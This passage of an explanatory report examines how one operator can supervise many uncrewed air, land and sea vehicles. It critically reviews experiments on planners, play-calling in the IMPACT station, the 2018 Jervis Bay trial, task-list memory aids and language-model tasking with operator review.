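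The operator decided which tasks were worth doing, but not which vehicle did them. She labelled each new target as hostile, friendly or unknown, gave it a priority, and approved every weapon release. If she wanted the vehicles to search elsewhere, she could click on the map to create a search task there. The software planned the routes, scheduled return visits to known targets and sent vehicles home to refuel.

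The operator had to approve each new task list before it went to the vehicles. A comparison screen showed the current plan beside the one the software proposed, with coloured shapes for the area each would search and the share of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks it included. She could drag a missing task into the plan to see whether it would fit. If the vehicles lacked the time or fuel for it, or higher-priority tasks came first, the software removed it.

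The software could usually produce a better plan about every ten seconds. The experimenters held most of these plans back and prompted the operator, with a green button and a sound, every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Each participant did a ten-minute session at each interval. For comparison, one person played an obedient operator in 27 sessions, accepting every proposal and never adding a search task.

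### What the person added

The participants Cummings and colleagues analysed found up to 50 percent more targets than the obedient operator, and over 20 percent more at every prompt interval. They also searched up to 30 percent more area when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds. When prompts came every 120 seconds, they searched about the same area but still found more targets, so they must have been choosing better places to search or better times to return to them.

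They made no measurable difference to the number of hostile targets destroyed or to tracking, which the software did successfully 79 to 99 percent of the time. Tracking depends on fast calculations of where several targets and vehicles will be, and the operator could affect it only indirectly. Once she had identified a target, destroying it followed fixed rules, and the software held the armed aircraft in position until the order came.

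Participants searched significantly less area with prompts every 30 seconds than with prompts every 120 seconds. One likely reason is that the vehicles searched when they had no other task, and new tracking and attack tasks had to wait for the next approved plan. A longer interval therefore left more time for searching. In a mission where an attacker might reach the pier in five minutes, the same delay could do much more harm.

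Participants were busy for 44 percent of the session on average, well below the 70 percent threshold, and the interval did not significantly affect this. The 44 percent excludes time spent watching the screen, so it understates how much attention the job took.

All these results come from nine of the 31 participants. Cummings and colleagues found that only those nine had followed the instruction to review the plans when prompted, and excluded the other 22, who performed worse, from the analysis. The nine didn't simply accept the software's plans; they changed about 30 percent of them. But the experimenters selected these top performers after seeing how everyone had behaved, then compared them with the software working almost alone. The improvement of up to 50 percent therefore shows what willing and capable operators can add, and an average recruit would probably add less. The nine also played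 more video games than average. None had military experience, and the participants who did disliked uncrewed vehicles, which is awkward for a system intended for soldiers.

### Why a fast planner is brittle

The planner was fast because it considered only factors that its designers had identified in advance and could express as numbers. It searched for the plan with the highest score on those factors. If something else mattered, the planner would still maximize the score without accounting for it. It would also rank a new plan above the existing one for scoring 1 percent higher, when an experienced person might judge the existing plan good enough and keep it.

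One simplification was that each vehicle planned only four waypoints ahead, because the number of possible search routes grows exponentially with their length. A vehicle could therefore overlook a promising area further away, though the operator could correct this by creating a search task there. The planner also assumed that targets did not react to the vehicles searching for them, which may be true of a fisherman but not of an intruder who hides when he hears a drone.

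The planner accounted for uncertainty about the targets. Its map of where an unseen target might be grew less precise over time, and it sent vehicles back to look. But it could not represent uncertainty about its own vehicles' positions, health or abilities. When Aircraft 3 went silent on its way to Hale's fence, such a planner could have kept assigning it tasks, whereas Hale might suspect that the aircraft had come down and leave it out of her plans until she knew.

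### What fan-out leaves out

The fan-out formula doesn't fit this planner well. The operator dealt with tasks and task lists, so there was no separate interaction time for each vehicle. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme state the usual assumptions: the vehicles are identical, they work independently, and the operator deals with them one at a time. Hale's fleet meets none of these. If Boat 1 leaves the pier, for example, Boat 2 has to cover for it.

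Even for identical vehicles, the two average times don't show how the operator divides her attention. Crandall and colleagues model how she chooses the next vehicle, how long the choice takes, and how a vehicle's condition changes with and without her attention. They estimate the model from logs of people at work and then run it as a simulation. Two operators with the same interaction time can get very different results if one always goes to the most urgent vehicle and the other to the nearest icon.

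When Hale turns from the fence to the boat, she needs a few seconds to recall what was happening there. This delay is particularly hard to measure. The MIT software recorded when somebody selected an aircraft, but it couldn't detect when that person understood its situation again. The formula also treats all waiting alike, although an aircraft with five minutes to spare can wait one minute without harm, while a boat that waits a minute for permission to intercept may arrive too late.

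*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* tests, with multiple robots, whether a better model could direct the operator's attention. It concludes that computed advice should guide operators rather than dictate to them, because small changes in the situation can make the model much less accurate. Less directive advice would have helped the MIT operators who chased delays on the active console's advice.

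*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual measure of neglect time mixes up how long a robot can manage alone with how long the operator believes it can. Suppose an aircraft can manage alone for 180 seconds, but Hale doesn't trust it and checks it after 60. If each check takes 20 seconds, the original formula gives her a fan-out of four, although the aircraft would allow ten. If she trusts it too much and returns after 300 seconds, it will have performed badly for two minutes. The aircraft's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and how close she gets to that limit depends partly on how well her trust is calibrated.

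*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports three experiments in which this model predicted people's actual fan-out significantly more accurately than the older models, which were too optimistic. The dissertation also extends the model to operators who command robots in groups, as they may when calling a play, a named task whose details the software fills in. Operators had to command groups to control large numbers of robots, but they then saw less of each robot and had less power to redirect it. Observability and directability, two of the main design principles, therefore become harder to provide as the fleet grows.

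### Fleets of different vehicles

For a mixed fleet, it is simpler to add up the share of the operator's time that each vehicle takes, which is IT / (NT + IT). Suppose each of Hale's four aircraft needs 20 seconds in every 200, each of her two ground vehicles 15 seconds in every 300, and each of her two boats 30 seconds in every 300. Together, the aircraft take 40 percent of her time, the ground vehicles 10 percent and the boats 20 percent, for a total of 70 percent before counting the time she spends switching between vehicles.

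The difficulty of watching a vehicle also depends on its type. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people monitored a simulated car in some trials and a drone in others. In each trial, up to three other vehicles approached from about 50 metres away at 15 metres per second. They could approach the car from eight positions at ground level and the drone from 14 positions at three heights. The participants then reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order, and rated their own situation awareness and workload.

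With screens alone, average awareness was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone, and workload was higher for the drone. Wang and colleagues also tried a vest that showed each danger's horizontal direction by vibrating at a particular spot on the wearer's back, even for dangers ahead. In the drone trials, an extra vibration on the chest or abdomen showed that the danger was coming from above or below. Awareness rose to 25.5 for the car and 21.5 for the drone with both vest and screens, and to 23.7 and 21.5 with the vest alone. Neither arrangement significantly changed workload.

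A vest like this might shorten the unnoticed waits that dominated the MIT experiment, but the evidence is indirect. The scores measure how aware participants felt, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often participants located the dangers correctly. Oddly, participants felt more aware with the screens off, but they may only have been more confident because the vest told them where to attend. The paper describes no false or missing signals, which Hale would have to expect from real sensors on a windy night. The difference between car and drone is also hard to interpret, because the drone trials had more possible positions and a more complicated set of vibrations.

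Nobody in the experiment had to watch a car and a drone at the same time. The results therefore support using separate figures for different kinds of vehicle, but a commander can't use them to estimate how long Hale needs to switch attention from a patrol vehicle at the fence to an aircraft overhead. To measure that, researchers would have to give people a mixed fleet and interrupt their work on one vehicle with an alarm from another.

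## Tasking vehicles by calling plays: the IMPACT control station and its field trial

Hale can supervise more vehicles if each instruction takes less of her time. Play calling shortens an instruction to a type of task and a place. When she orders "air surveillance, fuel pier", software chooses the aircraft, the route and the sensor settings. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) built a control station called IMPACT around this method. In 2018, one person used a five-nation version of it to manage 17 vehicles at a trial in Australia.

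### The captain's playbook

The method goes back to a project for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which wanted one person to control at least five uncrewed combat aircraft. At the time, a single uncrewed aircraft over Afghanistan reportedly occupied four or five people. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, took their model from the captain of a sports team. A quarterback in American football can direct his whole team while running and throwing because he calls a play instead of directing each player's movements. The play sets a goal and a range of acceptable behaviour for each player. The players have learned it in advance, and he relies on them to adapt it to what the other side does.

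Software needs an equivalent of what the players have learned. Miller and colleagues use a task model, a chart of tasks and subtasks that the commander and the planning software share. In their example, a ground attack must include a flight to the target, an attack and a flight home. It may also include suppressing the enemy's defences with artillery, a decoy or a separate attack. The chart specifies that the commander must supply the target but the planning software may choose the route.

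The commander can give as much detail as he likes, and the planner checks whether his instructions are feasible and fills in the rest. If he orders only a ground attack on a certain bridge, the planner decides almost everything else. If he adds that one aircraft must act as a decoy, the planner builds the rest of the plan around the decoy. A separate program adjusts the plan during the flight.

A short order to a person or a machine is safe only if the subordinate knows the job, the supervisor knows the subordinate's limits, and both understand the order in the same way. If Hale calls the "defend pier" play expecting a boat to block the approach, but the planner's chart defines it as circling overhead with a camera, she will discover the mismatch too late.

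Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, use delegation to redefine the level of automation. A level describes who does each task and with what authority, rather than assigning one number to the whole system. This answers the objection that a single number on the ten-level scale can't describe a team, but not the objection that levels leave out what team members must tell each other while they work.

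### Who adjusts the automation

A console with plays is adaptable, because Hale decides how much to delegate each time. Adaptive automation would make that decision for her. If she stopped answering messages, for example, the software might infer that she was overloaded and take over the fence patrol. Miller and Parasuraman favour adaptable automation, which they expect to improve situation awareness, balance workload and raise performance.

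According to Miller and colleagues, most of these benefits come from keeping the operator involved in creating, reviewing and monitoring the plan. Hale knows the software is running the fence patrol if she handed it over herself. If the software took it over while she was on the radio, she might send the same vehicle elsewhere or keep watching a patrol that no longer needed her. MITRE's evaluators found a similar fault in the IMPACT prototype, which started some tasks without explanation.

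Adaptive automation has the advantage of requiring nothing from a person who has no attention to spare. Delegating takes effort, and Hale needs to delegate most when she is busiest. Calling a play reduces that effort to a few seconds, but she can't call one for an event she hasn't noticed. Adaptive automation and delegation can be combined. For example, Hale might agree before her shift that the software may take over the fence patrol if she is silent for a minute.

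### One play from start to finish

Miller was working with AFRL staff before IMPACT existed. He wrote *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Miller, Draper and colleagues, 2013) with several people who went on to build the station. In *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) describe how the station joins the interface for calling plays to software that allocates vehicles, plans routes and recommends courses of action.

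Suppose that Hale had IMPACT at 02:12 and wanted a look at the unidentified boat. She right-clicks its position, and a ring of icons around the pointer shows only the plays possible there. She picks air surveillance. An agent compares the available aircraft by flying time, fuel use and weather, and recommends Aircraft 4. An algorithm then finds the quickest route that avoids closed airspace, and the route appears on the map as a dashed line. When she clicks a tick to confirm, the aircraft sets off and the line becomes solid. A monitoring program then follows the play. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) gives the example of an alert when a vehicle won't arrive on time.

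Before she confirms, Hale can change any part of this, including the aircraft, the sensor, the priority of the task and the shape of the loop the aircraft will fly. She needs these controls when she has information the agent lacks. If she can see from her window that fog is coming in, she can enter poor visibility, and the agent may then select a vehicle with a different sensor. She can also build a play from scratch, or steer a single vehicle with mouse and keyboard.

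She does all this on the lowest of the station's central screens, which the designers call the sandbox. The screen above it always shows where the vehicles really are. Hale can therefore draft a plan that uses Boat 1, change it to Boat 2 and look at the new route, without covering up the live map or moving either boat. (AFRL's displays for comparing plans later served in experiments on how much an agent should explain.)

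On the ten-level scale, the choice of vehicle and route is at level 5, because the agent acts only after Hale approves. But that level doesn't reflect that she started the exchange and chose the task. Unlike the operator of the MIT planner, she deals with one event at a time and can pick the vehicle herself.

### Whether plays improve performance

*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision (2005)* reports early experiments in which people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. They could use plays, set waypoints by hand, or do both. The flexible interface improved performance.

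A later comparison was less favourable. In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018) recruited six pairs of young men who played a lot of video games and had no military experience. Each pair shared three or five simulated aircraft, with one man watching a building in a city and the other a suburban road. They had to attack armed vehicles, track military ones, mark civilian ones and answer chat messages. In some trials they steered the aircraft and cameras by hand. In others they could call three plays, for watching a place, patrolling a road or preparing a weapon.

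| Measure | By hand | With plays | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, weighted by priority | 62% | 66% | No |
| Civilian vehicles marked correctly | 58% | 66% | Yes |
| Armed vehicles attacked correctly | 56% | 60% | No |
| Time to attack in the city | 65 seconds | 33 seconds | Yes |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 55% | Yes, in favour of steering by hand |

The abstract reports better overall performance with plays, but neither overall scores nor workload differed significantly between plays and manual control. Plays clearly helped where one fitted the job closely, as the weapon play did in the city. Fern and colleagues had predicted this, and one participant wrote that plays were best for setting up surveillance. The pairs also tried a set of camera aids, including one that pointed two cameras at the same spot. They scored only 48 percent with these aids, significantly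 worse than with manual control. Yet they rated the aids as highly as the plays for usefulness, so such ratings are a poor guide to whether a tool improves results.

Behymer (2017) reports the main evaluation of IMPACT in *Interface Design for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles*. Eight people with military experience, six of whom had flown uncrewed aircraft, defended a simulated base with four aircraft, four ground vehicles and four boats. They trained for a day and then did four trials of an hour each, two with IMPACT, which by then had 25 plays, and two with a baseline interface that represented the equipment of the time and had no plays. With each interface, they did one simpler and one more complex trial, which differed in the number and timing of tasks.

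Participants performed better with IMPACT on several measures and preferred it. They needed significantly fewer mouse clicks to task the vehicles and rated the system more usable. Draper and colleagues conclude that the approach supports effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles.

The saving in clicks is almost automatic, because a play bundles many commands into one. The advantage on mission tasks is more important, but we can't tell from the experiment what produced it, because IMPACT had the plays, the recommending agent and a new set of displays, and the baseline had none of them. Behymer credits the display design, which is meant to let people see directly what they can do in their situation. The plays could equally be responsible. To separate the two effects, the experimenters would have needed a third interface with the same displays and no plays.

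The figure of twelve vehicles also needs a qualification, because the operators moved the vehicles but didn't watch their cameras. A member of the research team played a sensor operator, who studied the pictures and reported what was in them. The operators called plays in response to messages from this person and from a commander. When Hale looks at the camera on Boat 1 at 02:15, she is doing a job that IMPACT's operators didn't have. The experiment is therefore evidence that one person can task twelve vehicles when at least one other person watches the cameras.

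Even so, the eight operators were busy, calling 388 plays in their 16 hours with IMPACT, or about one every two and a half minutes. An operator setting every waypoint by hand for land, sea and air vehicles would have struggled to give so many orders.

### Mouse, touch and speech

Operators could call a play in IMPACT by clicking an icon, touching it or speaking a command. They overwhelmingly used the mouse, although the designers had expected them to switch between methods, perhaps speaking while their hands were busy.

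In a first experiment with six vehicles and 13 plays, six people completed a 20-minute mission. Only two used speech to call plays, and only one used touch but never completed a play correctly that way. The touchscreen icons were just over 6 millimetres across, whereas the US military standard recommends about 15. The speech recogniser got 22 percent of words wrong, even in phrases it was built to accept. Several people still liked the idea of speaking, especially those from base security, because the commands resembled their own radio calls. When a spoken call worked, it took nearly as long as a call made with the mouse, with an average difference of 2.5 seconds.

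The designers then enlarged the icons to about 8 millimetres and the recogniser's vocabulary from 84 words to 322, but this did not help. In the evaluation with twelve vehicles, the recogniser got 23 percent of words wrong in phrases it was built to accept, and 34 percent across everything operators said to it. Of the 388 plays, operators called 385 with the mouse, three by speech and none by touch. The most popular method was the ring of icons on the map, which seven of the eight operators used.

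Two operators who called plays by speech didn't confirm them straight away. They left the play's window open while they dealt with other events, and the vehicles waited for their consent. These calls took 14 minutes on average to complete. Clicking on the map puts the pointer close to the tick that confirms the play, but an operator who calls a play by speech is more likely to feel that she has already given the order.

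Speech worked much better for questions. When the commander asked how long it would take to get a vehicle to a certain gate, operators mostly asked the agent aloud, despite the poor recognition. A misheard question wastes a few seconds, while a misheard order can send a boat to the wrong place. Recognition has improved greatly since 2017, so these figures would be a misleading guide to how Hale would use speech today, but a misheard order is still more serious than a misheard question.

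### Seventeen vehicles at Jervis Bay

Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States turned the station into Allied IMPACT (AIM) and tested it at Jervis Bay, on the Australian coast, in November 2018. SLDinfo's *Autonomous Warrior 2018* (2019) describes the wider event as a major demonstration of robotic and autonomous systems for coastal defence. The event combined an industry exhibition, exercises with equipment already in service, and the five nations' scientific trials, which the scientists nicknamed "The Wizard of Aus".

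AIM joined 22 components from 14 organisations. One used simulations of how intruders might behave to recommend where to search. Another was an on-screen human avatar that briefed the operator, answered questions and explained plans. Pongracic and colleagues report that a single operator used this system to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles. Six were real, including air, ground and sea vehicles, and eleven were simulated.

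There were two sets of trials, and they provide different evidence.

| | Live trials | Synthetic trials |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 6 | 7 |
| Person at the controls | An operator experienced with AIM | The visiting military experts |
| Role of the seven experts | To watch, comment and rate the system | To operate it |
| Mission | Stopping smugglers, protecting a unit or defending a base | One simulated hour with parts of all three, in 35 tasks |

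In the trials' published results, operators completed more than 92 percent of the mission on average. They took about 100 seconds to respond to an intruder and 69 seconds to answer a question from the commander, and more than 95 percent of their answers were correct. Pongracic and colleagues don't say which trials these averages come from, but they mention collecting operator performance data only for the synthetic ones. The 92 percent therefore probably comes from simulation rather than from one person commanding 17 real vehicles at sea.

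Thirty-five tasks in an hour is an average of one every 103 seconds. If all tasks count equally, completing 92 percent leaves fewer than three undone. The experts dropped some lower-value tasks when they were busy, as a good supervisor should if the tasks really were of low value. The response time is harder to judge without knowing the mission. In 100 seconds, Hale's boat would travel about 620 metres, almost a third of its way to the pier, leaving her nearly four minutes. That is enough to send Boat 1 if it is close by. The same response would be too late against a drone flying five times as fast.

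Six of the seven experts saw great value in the system for future operations, six thought it could reduce the number of people needed, and all seven thought it could shorten response times. They also rated their situation awareness as high. Ratings of trust and of the nine teaming heuristics were more mixed, which Pongracic and colleagues attributed to the system's immaturity or the experts' limited understanding of it.

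Mixed trust may be appropriate, because an expert with calibrated trust should give low ratings to any parts of a system that are immature. To test whether trust was calibrated, the trial would have had to compare how often each expert relied on a recommendation with how often the recommendation was right. A general trust rating can't replace that comparison.

The trial also had no control condition, so it can't show that AIM improved anything. Nobody did the same 35 tasks with existing equipment, or with three operators dividing the vehicles between them, so we don't know whether the 100 seconds is shorter or longer than current practice would take. The experts' view that the system would save time and people is an informed prediction from a small sample of seven. If only 65 percent of all such experts thought AIM could shorten response times, seven chosen at random would still all agree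 about one time in twenty (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). These seven were not chosen at random, and they had watched a practised operator use the system.

The trial showed that components from five countries can work together, that one console can command real vehicles on land, at sea and in the air, and that experienced military people can run a busy hour-long simulation after limited exposure to the system. Many laboratory prototypes never get that far. The live trials provide better evidence about the equipment, while the simulated ones provide better evidence about the operators, but no trial put a newcomer in charge of the real vehicles.

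### From one operator to several

Since 2018, researchers have mostly used the station to study teams. AFRL added a Task Manager, which lists each operator's remaining tasks, and used it to compare delegation with fixed roles when the teammate is a person or an agent. Oldham, Ruff and colleagues (2024) added displays that let one operator borrow another's vehicle, and tried them with eleven people who had been MQ-9 pilots or sensor operators or had battle management experience. If her neighbour along the coast had an idle aircraft, Hale could use these displays to ask for it during a play.

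Another AFRL-style station, TECUMSA, extended plays to crewed aircraft. Across two evaluations, 15 Army aviators acted as the commander of a simulated air assault and called plays to task both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Stottler Henke's *SCOUT* describes a planner, first built for NASA and later developed further for the US Air Force, that uses plays to keep small groups of drones working as a team when they lose contact with the operator. This ability matters more in a war than at Jervis Bay, because an enemy will try to jam the link.

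Researchers have also separately tested giving a single order to a group of vehicles, which is one part of the approach. In 2025, Aldridge, Errico and colleagues asked 22 people at the US Military Academy to move four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation (*Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*). In one condition, participants set waypoints for each robot. In the other, they set one waypoint for the group at each of three lines, and software held the formation. Participants correctly answered 93 percent of questions about the situation with group control and 88 percent with individual control, a significant difference. The formation score was also higher with group control, but only because the software kept the wedge perfect.

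Group control did not significantly reduce time, workload or difficulty of use. The mission followed a straight line across flat ground and took about four minutes, so there was little work to save. Participants also placed the group's waypoints before the robots set off, using different software than in the other condition. They may have been more aware of the situation simply because they had finished planning.

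By 2026, the aim of having one operator control many kinds of equipment had extended to weapons. Defence Leaders reports that Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory held a live trial in Texas in March 2026, in which one operator controlled sensors, uncrewed aircraft, target designators and ground-launched missiles at the same time. The system, Assured Intent Messaging, shares the abbreviation AIM with Allied IMPACT, but it is a standard for messages between machines, and no evidence so far shows that it descends from Allied IMPACT. Like the five nations' system, it has to get equipment from different makers to accept the same order. A common message format would let a new kind of boat receive Hale's play, but somebody would still have to define the play.

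### When no play fits

At 02:16 the boat off the pier stops, somebody slips over the side, and the boat turns back out to sea. Hale has plays for inspecting a boat and watching the pier, but none for finding a swimmer in the dark.

Researchers working for the US Army called such cases "non-optimal play environments" and began a series of experiments on them. They already had evidence that plays help in the situations they were designed for. They worried that in other situations operators might become complacent, expect the play to work as usual, lose practice in doing the job by hand, or accept a poor plan through automation bias.

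Hale has three options. She can call the play closest to what she needs and change it, for instance by ordering air surveillance of the pier and selecting the infrared camera. This is quick and probably right if the change is small, but the agent will still plan for the original task. It may cover the whole pier with a high, wide loop from which a head in the water is almost invisible, and the console will show the play as going well because the aircraft arrived on time. She can also build a new play from its parts, which takes time she may not have, or steer one aircraft herself and neglect the other seven vehicles.

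IMPACT allows all of these, but its evaluation shows little about how well they work. Its designers had studied base defence closely and wrote plays for the events they expected. For some events, the console listed the standard response with a button for the matching play. A stricter test would include a few events that match nothing on the menu and compare how quickly operators handle them with IMPACT and with the baseline. Baseline operators might well do better there, since they would have spent the previous hour directing vehicles without plays.

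Adding plays after each surprise would help, and the chart of tasks makes this easier because a play for finding a swimmer can reuse the steps for flying to a place and pointing a camera from other plays. But IMPACT went from 13 plays to 25 between its two experiments, and pilots who tried an earlier system had already worried about remembering the spoken commands if the list grew long. A menu that shows only the plays possible at the chosen place keeps the list on the screen short, but it can't help Hale realise that none of the six icons in front of her is the right one.

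## Memory aids for operators of many vehicles

IMPACT's ring of icons lets Hale recognise a play on the map instead of recalling its name. But most of the things she has to remember during a night shift aren't on any menu. These things fall into four groups, shown here with invented examples.

| What Hale has to remember | Example | How her memory fails | What could hold it for her |
|---|---|---|---|
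| The command vocabulary | The phrase that orders a watch on the pier | She can't produce wording that the software accepts | Icons, a printed list, software that takes ordinary language |
| Unfinished tasks | Calling the guard when the convoy reaches the bridge | The moment passes and nothing prompts her | A task list or an alarm |
| The state of each vehicle | Aircraft 2 has to land by 02:25 | Her picture goes out of date while she looks elsewhere | A live map, a log of changes |
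| Facts from the briefing | The water by the eastern buoy is too shallow for the boats | She heard it hours ago and doesn't connect it with tonight's plan | Rules in the planner, notes on the map |

Hale notices right away only when she forgets a command, because the software does nothing. She can then check a list of phrases, which IMPACT kept on a side monitor. In the other three cases, she carries on as if nothing were wrong. For example, her idea of where Boat 2 is can be out of date without feeling any different to her. Training doesn't prevent this; planners in the US Air Force's DASH experiments also forgot material from their briefing.

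### Coming back after an interruption

If Hale spends two minutes on the phone, her picture of the vehicles goes out of date and she may lose track of what she was doing. Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested a remedy on nine students, each supervising four simulated aircraft for 35 minutes. Six times, the experimenters sent the student next door for about two minutes to find streets and buildings on an online map. After each interruption, the student had to deal with whatever had happened and then list the critical events.

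One group had the ordinary displays, including a message history with critical events in red. The other two also had a timeline with a bookmark for each event, and clicking a bookmark showed the map as it was at that moment. One of these two groups could also replay a stretch of time at about ten times normal speed.

Students with a timeline detected 90 percent of events, compared with 75 percent for students without one, but they didn't recover significantly faster. The paper reports that the timeline significantly improved decisions in simple situations, but the result (p = 0.102) narrowly misses even the researchers' lenient threshold of 0.1. With an average of three people per group, only a very large effect would have been convincing.

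In a simple situation with only one sensible response, students without the timeline glanced at the map and acted. Those with it usually went through the bookmarks and messages first, which may have slowed them down. Several found the timeline cluttered. They relied on the bookmarks for targets and danger areas, and used those for changes in aircraft status only to fill in the list of events afterwards.

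In complex situations, the best decision depended on earlier events. For example, a danger area had appeared across an aircraft's route and was drifting south, so the better detour was to the north. A current map shows where the area is but not where it is heading. Students with bookmarks tended to recover faster in these cases, but they chose no better (p = 0.816), apparently because they still had to work out how the old map related to the new one. Scott and colleagues suggest drawing traces of past events on the live map. On Hale's console, that could be a fading trail behind the unidentified boat, which would show her straight away that it had turned towards the pier.

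Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings got a clearer result in 2014 with an aid for a mission commander who oversees a team of operators. According to the University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations*, people recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately with the aid.

### The Task Manager

A replay can show Hale what changed while she was on the phone, but not what she had promised to do. IMPACT's designers built the Task Manager to keep track of those commitments. Most of IMPACT's mission events arrive in a chat window, where an agent picks out the ones that call for action and adds an icon for each to the operator's task list (Frost, Calhoun and colleagues, 2019, *Collaboration Interface Supporting Human-Autonomy Teaming for Unmanned Vehicle Management*).

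Suppose the command post sends Hale a message at 02:12 asking her to identify the boat off the pier and report back. An icon for the task appears in the top row because it has the highest priority, and lower rows hold lower-priority tasks. A solid circle around the icon means the task is hers. A dotted circle would mean it belongs to a teammate, and a circle of dots and dashes would mean they share it. When she clicks the icon, a window opens with the original message, the time since the task arrived, and a list of subtasks showing which are finished. She can also hand a subtask to a teammate from there.

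The list works as an external memory because it records what the order said as well as the fact that it was given. If a call from the gate interrupts Hale while she is moving Boat 1 into position, she can return to the list, see that she has done the first subtask but not the second, and reread what the command post asked for. Without the list, she might remember that she had to identify the boat but forget that someone was waiting for the answer.

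The window helps less with tasks that don't come through chat. Hale made her promise to the guard by radio, so she has to enter it herself when she is busiest. The window also shows how long ago a task arrived, but for Aircraft 2 she needs to know how much time is left. And a list helps only if she looks at it or it sounds an alarm.

The agent can also misread a message. The designers expected this and reasoned that an operator who could see both the chat and the list would notice any mismatches. She probably would if she compared them, but she would have to reread the chat, which the list is meant to spare her.

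### The redesign

Twenty-four people used the Task Manager in an experiment on team structure, half with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one. Frost, Ruff and Behymer report their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 (best): 4.46 for how well it prioritised tasks, 4.42 for making the next steps clear, 4.38 for look and feel, and 4.04 for how intuitive the icons were. These ratings are high, but they can't show that the Task Manager reduced forgetting, because everyone in the experiment had it.

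People complained mainly about having to "drill down" into a task to see important details, especially how much of it was finished. An operator with six tasks who wanted to know which were incomplete had to open them one at a time and remember the status of each, so using the memory aid created a small memory task.

| Complaint | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is hidden inside the task | The subtasks appear only in the pop-up window | A bar under the icon has one section per subtask, shaded when it is done |
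| It is hard to tell which play serves which task | Each play has its own colour | Each task has a colour, and the plays called for it share that colour |
| It is hard to see who has which task | The style of the circle shows the owner | "Mine" and "shared" tasks are in separate columns, and a button reveals a column for each teammate |

The bar seems a clear improvement because it puts the fact operators most want where they are already looking. The other two changes are compromises. If Hale calls one play to watch the boat and another to search the water beside it, both now have the same colour, which links them to the task but makes them harder to tell apart. Participants disagreed about whether the list should show a teammate's tasks, though all valued being able to look them up. The redesign hides these tasks by default, so Hale has to remember to check whether a colleague has finished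 something she is waiting for.

Frost, Ruff and Behymer expected operators to perform better with the new version and to prefer it, and they proposed comparing performance with the two versions. Preference alone would be weak evidence, as it was for Fern and colleagues' camera aids.

### Giving orders in ordinary language

Since 2025, several groups have tried to eliminate the command vocabulary. The operator says or types what she wants, and a large language model turns it into tasks for the vehicles. Hale could write "somebody has gone into the water by the pier, find him", although IMPACT has no play for finding a swimmer. *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) describes an interface that accepts vague or incomplete instructions and asks short questions to fill the gaps, so nobody has to remember rigid command templates. It then displays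 its interpretation, which the commander has to confirm.

In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) had ten drone operators direct three simulated drones over a disaster area. One drone mapped obstacles, another searched for survivors and a third kept up the radio link. Each operator tried four methods in each of ten scenarios, for 400 missions in all. A mission failed if a drone collided with something, lost the link or flew into a zone of strong wind.

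| Method | Missions that succeeded | Average time | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator writes the program in Python | 87% | 1,295 seconds | 71.2 |
| The model plans without background knowledge or worked examples | 11% | 393 seconds | 68.5 |
| The model has both, and its first plan runs without review | 62% | 387 seconds | 42.8 |
| The same, but the operator reviews and corrects the plan | 94% | 463 seconds | 28.3 |

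The comparison with Python favors the model, because few operators in the field would write a program in the middle of a rescue. A set of plays would be a fairer comparison. Workload fell by 42.9 points, or 60 percent, though the paper reports the drop as 42.9 percent. In the paper's table, workload is lower with review than without, as above, but the text reverses the two scores and describes review as a small added burden. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether checking the plans added to workload.

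The rise from 62 to 94 percent also reflects more than how well people catch misunderstandings. Half of the failures without review came from wind zones that appeared at least a minute into the mission, so no plan made at the start could have allowed for them. Operators who corrected a plan after a weather alert were supplying information the model didn't have, which is valuable but different from noticing that the model has misread an order. Ji and colleagues write that operator approval completely removes the risk of errors introduced by the model, yet 6 percent of the reviewed missions still failed. Their model, Qwen-14B-Chat, is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so 62 percent is a poor guide to what a current model would achieve alone.

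The jump from 11 to 62 percent is relevant to a different memory burden, remembering the kind of facts an operator gets from a briefing. Ji and colleagues added such background knowledge, including the drones' limits and standard search tactics, together with the worked examples, so we don't know how much each contributed. But software that holds these facts can apply them every time.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, go further and write the rules in formal logic. One rule for robots at an industrial accident is to rescue casualties before fighting major fires. The language model fills in the steps, but only in an order that the rules permit. In a study with 18 volunteers, the average number of interventions fell from 3.49 with manual planning to 0.79 with the system, and people without relevant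 expertise planned in 48 seconds rather than 101. (The abstract also reports a 49 percent fall in physiological stress, but in the results that figure comes from the workload questionnaire, and stress fell by 11.2 percent.)

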